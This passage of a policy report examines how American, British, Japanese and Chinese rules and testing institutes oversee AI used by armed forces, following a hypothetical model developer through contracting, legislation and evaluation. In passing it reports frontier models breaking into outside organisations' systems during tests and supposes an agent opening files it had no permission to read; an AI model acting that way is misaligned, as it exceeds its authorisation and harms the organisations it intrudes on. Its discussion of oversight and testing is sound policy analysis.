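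*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter to model developers because the senior review could then cover a language model that ranks targets for a human planner. Deciding where the chain begins would be difficult, since translators and weather forecasts also contribute to air strikes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tightening the existing terms, which people already confuse with one another.

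### British and Japanese rules

Britain's rules cover more kinds of AI. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is internal policy that ministry staff must follow, and this one covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and check a system throughout its life. The model that ranks targets for a human planner would therefore come under JSP 936, though not under the American review.

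JSP 936 directs the British Ministry of Defence's own personnel and applies to suppliers only through contracts. An older rule, Defence Standard 00-056, also binds only companies whose contracts include it. It requires them to manage the safety of the equipment they supply and to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the equipment is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer that licenses a model to the main contractor on ordinary commercial terms would therefore not owe the ministry a safety case.

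Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for AI in defence equipment that is still in research and development. Officials first classify each project's risk by how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects then face two reviews. The legal and policy review is meant to stop any weapon that would kill without human involvement, and the technical review covers matters such as reliability and whether operators understand the system.

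These reviews come early, while the ministry can still change a design cheaply, which helps with equipment designed from scratch. But a general-purpose model may have been trained long before a Japanese project adopts it, so the review can't influence how the developer trained it. The guidelines also concern equipment, so they probably don't cover a chatbot used by staff officers.

### Following one duty to the developer

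Suppose a main contractor builds a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles by itself after launch, and a version of Halden's model interprets the drone's camera images. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the 2023 directive applies to weapons, require that staff understand how developers built the AI and can audit its data sources. The programme office therefore wants to know which images Halden used for training.

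It has a practical reason to ask, because if Halden trained the model on pictures from the army's own test range, the drone may do well there and badly elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning for one setting can produce this result. In their example, a model trained on varied landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may underperform in the tropics.

| Link in the chain | What should pass down | What can stop it |
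|---|---|---|
| Directive to programme office | Duty to audit data sources and test realistically | An urgent waiver |
| Programme office to main contractor | A list of documents and test results to deliver | The buyer leaves training data off the list |
| Main contractor to Halden | The same demands, written into the licence | Halden offers only its standard commercial terms |
| Halden to its own data suppliers | Records of where the images came from | Nobody kept the records |

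The link between the main contractor and Halden is the weakest. Federal purchasing rules have generally not required sellers of commercial software to hand over technical information that they don't give the public. Halden also has commercial reasons to refuse, since its choice of training data is a trade secret and publishers might sue over some of it. Unless the contractor negotiated for the data before choosing the model, it has little to bargain with.

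Halden might also withhold its own evaluation results. If its engineers had found that the model mistakes buses for troop carriers when the sun is low, the programme office would have to discover the problem for itself. It could photograph new scenes and measure how well the drone performed on them. But without knowing what Halden had trained the model on or where the model had failed before, the testers would have to guess which other scenes to try.

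Halden has broken no rule by refusing. The senior officials must decide whether to approve a weapon that they understand less well than they are meant to under the directive. If they approve it, the commander who launches it takes a risk that only Halden's engineers could have described.

Congress is considering changes that could limit what the government can require of suppliers in some ways and expand it in others. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The House version would limit the use of certain contract clauses for commercial products, which could make it harder to pass duties down to Halden. The right-to-repair provisions in both versions would give the government broader default rights to use technical data for its own purposes.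 But the Senate version does not address how those rights would reach commercial suppliers or subcontractors, and a right to repair a drone may not include the images used to train its software.

A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 reaches some AI suppliers through its rules for teams that use AI to write software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that for proprietary software, approved AI services must guarantee by contract that they won't share government data or use it to train outside models, and must let officials audit how they are used. The teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Such a record would show, for example, that a team had used version 4 of Halden's model, but it would not have to list what Halden trained it on.

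### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee also broadly endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

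Under the draft, "appropriate levels of human judgment" would require that human operators be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and it would have to send its controllers enough data to follow what it is doing. It would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

Halden's model would have difficulty meeting that last requirement. The drone could store each image and the label the model gave it, but a neural network has no readable chain of rules to record. If the model wrote an explanation of its choice, that explanation might not match the computation behind it. The main contractor would need Halden's help to offer anything better, but the draft places its duties on the department.

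The wording could also leave room for exceptions. S. 4682, a separate bill before the U.S. Congress, has similar rules on supervision and fail-safes, but they apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and some only "when appropriate given system design". A programme office could argue that human intervention is not practicable for a drone built to fly without a radio link.

A U.S. Senate (2026) bill published by Coons would also cover AI that is not itself a weapon. With some exemptions, the defence secretary would sort autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities into two levels by how much danger their failure would pose to people. A target-ranking model could fall into the higher level. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would make the Pentagon's operational test office publish standards for AI components in autonomous weapons, including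 benchmarks for reliability and security. Senator Mark Kelly wrote this bill with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it. Halden could run the published benchmarks before it had a military customer, and a main contractor could require the results in its licence.

The committee's draft would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help with general-purpose models because one fault may appear in several weapons that use the same model. It would help Halden's other customers only if the Pentagon told the company what it had learned.

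The draft would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, an officer could therefore still decide to launch based on a list of targets from a model.

### A smaller test office

The Senate draft relies on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to ensure that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments". Congress created the office in 1983 so that people independent of the services buying the weapons would judge the tests. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year as the Senate draft would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered its staff cut to 46.

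Congress sets the final budget and could reject the cut. If it passed both the new duties and the cut, a much smaller office would have to judge technology that is harder to judge. The services would still test their own weapons, but fewer independent specialists would check how they chose the scenarios or whether the enemy in a trial was too easy to beat.

Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare a command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a small headquarters office will design a purchasing process with rapid testing and fielding. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Its testers would know well how soldiers mean to use a drone, but they would work for a commander whose job is to put such drones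 into service, which is the conflict of interest that Congress tried to avoid in 1983.

A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons suggests how faster approval might work. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that officials should treat delay as an operational risk and explain any refusal in writing. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. The services need not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. There is a good case for these rules, because a base under drone attack is in danger while it waits for approval, and repeating an identical test teaches little. For AI, how often safety reviews are repeated would depend largely on whether officials count a new version of a model as a material change.

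### What the House and final texts keep

The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development and testing through to operation. The programme would cover all the department's AI, so it would apply to a fault that Pentagon testers found in a chatbot as well as to one in a weapon. The House committee's text also included a framework for putting AI models into service faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

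MeriTalk mentions no House counterpart to the Senate's rules on fail-safes or nuclear launch, though a news summary of so long a bill leaves out much. But in mid-July Representative Don Beyer was drafting the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) to require human oversight of these weapons, which suggests he did not think the House bill already did enough.

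A vote to begin debate on the Senate committee's version failed, and the Senate had still not debated it by late July. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that leaders of both chambers were close to releasing a combined text in early December. Her sources described how it would handle chip exports, so it is unclear whether the autonomous weapons rules survived. Incident reporting is more likely to survive because both chambers' bills contain a version of it.

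### Khlaaf and Myers West on safety standards

Whether these military rules are stricter than what AI companies do for civilian customers depends on how safety is defined. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering and lowered its standards, a practice they call "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

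In the older tradition, traced to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers then have to show that a system, in a particular use, stays below that threshold. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level, has four grades. A protective system at the lowest grade may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest grade may fail no more than 0.01% of the time.

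Khlaaf and Myers West find no comparable figure in frontier safety frameworks. A developer may promise to show that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but nobody can check the claim without a number or a definition. They also object that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set targets, when a safety case should test whether a system meets a target set by someone else. They see a similar weakness in red-teaming, because testers look for harmful answers in general without asking what would be harmful in a given job.

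Their strongest argument is that a system should be tested for its intended use. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its kind of flying, and no test certifies vehicles in general. Similarly, a high score on puzzles and exam questions is little evidence that a model can tell a tank from a tractor.

The paper's argument is weaker when applied to all frontier testing. The paper treats the danger of models acting on their own as speculative, but in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Failure rates are also a poor measure of some dangers. Engineers can measure how often a brake fails, but a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen keeps rephrasing the question until something works. A test for that danger has to imitate a determined opponent, even if the result can't be expressed as a percentage.

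Their paper analyzes concepts and documents and does not compare the accident rates of systems tested in the two ways. It also describes the Pentagon as part of the problem. Task Force Lima, which the department set up to study generative AI, examined general capabilities instead of applying established safety methods. The department then replaced it with a unit for rapid experiments. Established military standards may well be stricter than company practice, but they are little help if the armed forces don't apply them to the models they buy.

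### Ding's cases of software failure

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a reason to doubt that established military methods are enough. In *Machine Failing*, published in the Texas National Security Review, he asks how the way armed forces buy and develop software contributes to accidents. He compares four cases, tracing each from the software's development to the crisis, and weighs his explanation against the two usual ones, system complexity and organisational safety culture.

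Three of the four cases ended in deaths. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook a climbing Iranian airliner for a descending attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British and an American jet. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* lost track of which touch-screen console controlled the steering, and ten sailors died in a collision. In the fourth case, the 2021 Kabul airlift, planning software failed under the load, but developers in close contact with its users quickly repaired it.

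Ding blames a habit of fixing all requirements at the start and consulting the software's users only near the end, when changes are expensive. The *Vincennes* illustrates the problem. The Navy's own investigation found that the ship's combat system had worked as designed, so the system would have passed a test against its specification.

Ding's four cases can show how this kind of failure happens, but not how often. Ding chose well-documented events, and none involved a model like Halden's. The cases do suggest that strict testing offers limited protection if the testers check the wrong thing.

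### Testing a model with no fixed use

The two studies lead to different advice about general-purpose models. Ding's Kabul case supports updating them often in response to users. Khlaaf and Myers West would want evidence about a defined system, and an update may make that evidence out of date.

An update to Halden's model could invalidate a lot of test evidence. If the model mistook a civilian vehicle for a tank with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent tests without a mistake would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, that chance has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/*p* tests. A limit of one mistake in 100 requires about 300 tests without a mistake, and one in 10,000 requires about 30,000. The test images must also resemble what the drone will meet in combat. Unless the Pentagon could show that a new version behaved the same way on this task, it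 would have to repeat the tests.

For the drone this is laborious but possible, because its job is known. The Pentagon could approve one version for one task and refuse updates until someone had retested them, and a contract could require Halden to keep supporting the old version. But testers of a general assistant on GenAI.mil don't know which questions to sample from, because its users may ask it to summarise a report and then compare targets.

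The fiscal 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models themselves, along with guidelines for buying future ones, according to LawAI. If buyers made the results a condition of sale, Halden would have to cooperate to make the sale, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would add duties to report on security and unexpected behaviour. The Pentagon could use a common framework to reject a model that leaks data or is easy to manipulate, but not to show that a model is good at choosing targets, for the reason that Khlaaf and Myers West give.

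The Pentagon's software instruction suggests another approach for uses that nobody tested in advance. It requires people to treat AI-generated code as unverified and to review and test it as they would code written by hand. This requires nothing from the developer, so it still works if Halden withholds everything. But programmers can usually take a day to run their tests, while an officer who receives a list of targets during a battle may have only a few minutes to check it.

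## Government testing institutes and their access to military versions of models

An officer with only a few minutes to check a model's list of targets depends on whoever tested the model beforehand. That tester could be the developer, the armed forces or a civilian institute. Some governments run or support such institutes to test frontier models for severe dangers. An institute could test a version built for an army, but only if the developer or the army gives it access.

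### How an institute obtains and tests a model

The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. The new name follows a presidential order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*).

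No law requires a developer to give the institute access to its models. Halden, the hypothetical Californian company, would sign a voluntary agreement and give the testers access before release. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

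Developers often give testers a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards. If Halden's public model refuses to help break into a computer network, a tester learns how well the refusal works but little about what the model could do without it. With the refusals off, the tester can give the model a practice network and see how far it gets.

The institute's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives priority to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Agents are harder to test than chatbots. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explains that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. A military agent might produce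 a correct supply plan after opening files it had no permission to read.

Specialists from other agencies may join an evaluation and give feedback through a joint group, the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees only what the institute chooses to publish.

### What happens after a bad result

CAISI cannot block a release, so a bad result matters mainly if the developer acts on it. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The repair was quick and served the company's own interest. A finding that called for months of delay would be a much harder test of a voluntary agreement.

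A bad result could also have legal consequences in California, where SB 53 requires Halden to follow its published framework. If that framework rules out releasing a model above some danger threshold, Halden would find it hard to explain why it had released a model that government testers placed above that threshold.

The institute has even less influence over a military deployment, because the Pentagon decides what to field without needing CAISSI's approval. Repairs may also take longer to reach a military version. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the June national security memorandum orders agencies to ensure that nobody without prior approval can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. If CAISSI found a flaw and Halden fixed its public model the same day, the Pentagon's copy would keep the flaw until someone approved the change. The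 rule makes sense because an unexpected update could break a system during an operation.

### The American, British and Chinese institutes

| | United States: CAISSI | Britain: AI Security Institute | China: AI Safety and Development Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive policy, no statute | Executive policy, no statute | A coalition of existing institutions |
| Parent ministry | Commerce | Science, Innovation and Technology | None |
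| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | No known agreements of its own |
| Ties to defence and intelligence | Joint taskforce with the Pentagon, the NSA and others | Works with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre | Through some of its members |
| Power to stop a release or military use | None | None | None |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much | None of its own in 2025 |

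The British institute gained closer security ties in February 2025, when the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute stayed in the science ministry. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

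China's association is barely a testing institute. Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks founded it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI. In autumn 2025, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff and was not yet set up to do significant testing of its own. It mainly represented China in international discussions. An official at China's economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it, but its formal relationship with the state was unclear.

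Some of the association's members do test models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published an analysis of frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models, using software from the British institute. A developer could ignore the findings, but the internet regulator can use its filing system to hold back a public chatbot in China.

The association is also linked to the military through its members. The United States put one founder, the Beijing Academy of AI, on the Entity List in March 2025, a step that American officials usually justify by citing ties to foreign military activity. Another founder, the Institute of Automation, is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which won more PLA contracts than any other research institution in CSET's study. CSET's total is not broken down by institute, but a Chinese tester may well have colleagues who supply the PLA.

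Under state direction, Beijing could order a developer to give Shanghai AI Lab a military model without negotiating an agreement. There is no public sign that it has done so.

### From the 2024 memorandum to the 2026 order

President Biden gave the American institute its clearest role in National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024. He made it the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing and told it to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously by itself, or automate the development of other dangerous models. Biden assigned classified testing to other agencies, with the NSA responsible for cyber threats and the Energy Department for nuclear ones.

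Under the same memorandum, the institute was not responsible for evaluating AI systems, including military versions of models, for the government's own national security use. Agencies planning such use had to evaluate the systems themselves.

The institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce the following month. Its first members included the NSA, the Energy Department and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the CDAO, the Pentagon office that signed the four AI agreements of July 2025. The taskforce gave civilian testers access to specialists with security clearances, and it gave the CDAO, which buys frontier models, a role in testing them.

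In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that CAISI's core work of evaluating frontier models had changed little. But CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing, and Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it.

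President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with his own, NSPM-11. The White House addressed the new memorandum to fifteen officials, not including the commerce secretary. The institute kept its voluntary agreements and its position as industry's main contact. That position now depends on the commerce secretary's direction and the administration's AI policy, which a later secretary or president could change without congressional approval.

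Three days earlier, Trump had given the most important new testing job to the NSA, part of the Pentagon. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, requires agencies to build a classified benchmark for a model's cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is only consulted.

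A May draft excluded Commerce even from the consultation and allowed up to 90 days of access, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also bars reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licences or approval before release. A poor test result at either the NSA or CAISSI therefore cannot stop a release.

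This scheme is poorly suited to a version built only for the Pentagon. Halden's tuned model could qualify as covered, because coverage depends on what a model can do in cyberspace. But the period of access ends when the model is released to other partners. If the Pentagon is the only customer, that release may never happen, and the order sets no deadline for testing a model before soldiers use it.

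### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Just before the 1 August deadline, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. The incidents made the work already under way more urgent. In early May, Axios had linked the administration's change of mind to Anthropic's Mythos model in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

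Officials met the companies on 4 August to discuss the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Outsiders therefore know the order's general design, but not which scores make a model "covered" or what officials ask a developer to do after a worrying result.

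*Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard, says the review covers only closed models, which their developers control tightly. Models with downloadable weights would be exempt, although any army, including the PLA, can copy them. Testing these models before release matters more in one respect, because their developers cannot recall them afterwards. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that the United States still lacked "a statutory, predictable process" for evaluating frontier models.

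### Whether anyone has tested a military version

Neither CAISI's May release nor NIST's page on the institute mentions testing a model version built for armed forces. The joint reports that the American and British institutes published in late 2024 covered OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both intended for the public. The only public evidence that Anthropic tested its Claude Gov models is the company's own statement.

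The lack of public information is weak evidence that no test took place, because a classified test would probably leave no public trace. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments, and its evaluations of unreleased models could include a military version. The 2024 memorandum is better evidence, at least about the institute's original role, because it excluded such tests.

If Halden gives CAISSI the base model behind its public version, with the safeguards off, and the Pentagon's version comes from the same base, tests can still show roughly what dangerous knowledge both versions contain. They do not show how the tuning for the Pentagon changed the model's behaviour, or what the model does when officers connect it to intelligence databases or military software. A model that gives sound answers in a test may be much more dangerous once it can send commands.

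CAISSI has also tested a Chinese model related to ones that the PLA has sought. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released with downloadable weights in June 2026. American testers therefore needed no agreement with Zhipu to examine it, but they need Halden's cooperation to examine the version of its model that it sells to the US military.

### What security agencies bring to testing

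A developer that wants to know whether its model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon needs someone who knows which answers are correct, and that knowledge is largely classified. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had built a classifier for dangerous nuclear conversations with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads. In preliminary tests, the classifier separated worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. A civilian institute without cleared staff could not easily have judged the results.

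A statement on cryptography that the NSA and two other offices issued on 2 December 2026 is another example. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, American developers had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems. Withholding the names protects the public for a time, because attackers could use them before the software is repaired.

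Being closer to the president might also bring CAISSI prominence, and perhaps money, according to an argument reported by the Associated Press. Both would help the institute, which had no permanent leader in November after one director lost the job within days in April and his successor resigned a few months later.

### Narrower tests and hidden results

The range of risks that testers examine has already narrowed. Biden's 2024 list included models that act maliciously on their own, while the benchmark in Trump's 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI still works on biological and chemical dangers, but the NSA would not consider them when making a finding under the order. When Britain renamed its institute in 2025, ministers announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A security focus can still include loss of control, which the British institute has continued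 to study.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's emphasis on national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. These risks can matter in military use too. A cyber benchmark would not measure whether a model helps an analyst profile protesters. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* makes a related complaint about Trump's June memorandum, which calls for respect for civil liberties but gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them.

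CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press reports no official explanation, so it is unclear whether security concerns were the cause. A column in Semafor points out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, but suggests that officials may not yet have much of a method to keep secret. If that is right, publishing the framework would reveal its weaknesses, which gives officials a reason to resist publication and outside experts a reason to ask for it.

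A tester could publish its methods and general findings while keeping the most dangerous details secret. The cryptography statement did part of this by giving the agencies' overall conclusion. The public has no equivalent statement about the models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### When the tester works for the customer

The NSA evaluates frontier models and reportedly uses at least one of them, Mythos. It therefore has reason both to want capable cyber models to reach the government quickly and to find their flaws before relying on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses instead on the NSA's dual role in helping set the standard and deciding whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake.

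In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had weakened a random number generator that NIST had approved for use in encryption. NIST advised people to stop using it and later withdrew it. An agency that breaks foreign codes can have reasons to keep a weakness that a civilian tester would want to remove.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards and that cleared agencies make the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But the Pentagon, Halden's military customer, already funds work at the centres the federation names, so they would be less independent of the Pentagon than of Halden. A centre that answered to Congress or to a civilian department would be more independent of the military, though it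 would need time to recruit cleared staff.

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence for keeping the tester outside the Pentagon. Two months after being designated a supply chain risk, the company had a renegotiated testing agreement with CAISI. If the Pentagon had been the only tester, the contract dispute could have ended the testing too. In early May the administration was considering requiring the Pentagon to safety-test models for federal, state and local governments, but the June order did not include that requirement.

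The separation was incomplete even then. Collin Burns, the director who lost the job in April, had worked at Anthropic and given up his shares to take the post. According to Tom's Hardware, White House officials had reportedly been concerned about his ties to the company. Some concern was reasonable, because a former employee might judge his old firm too leniently. But a future director may conclude that the administration's disputes with suppliers can affect who runs the tests.

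In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November officials at the institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI would formally remain in the Commerce Department. Its staff could still send Halden an unwelcome result, but they might first have to discuss it with an administration that wants the armed forces to adopt new models faster.
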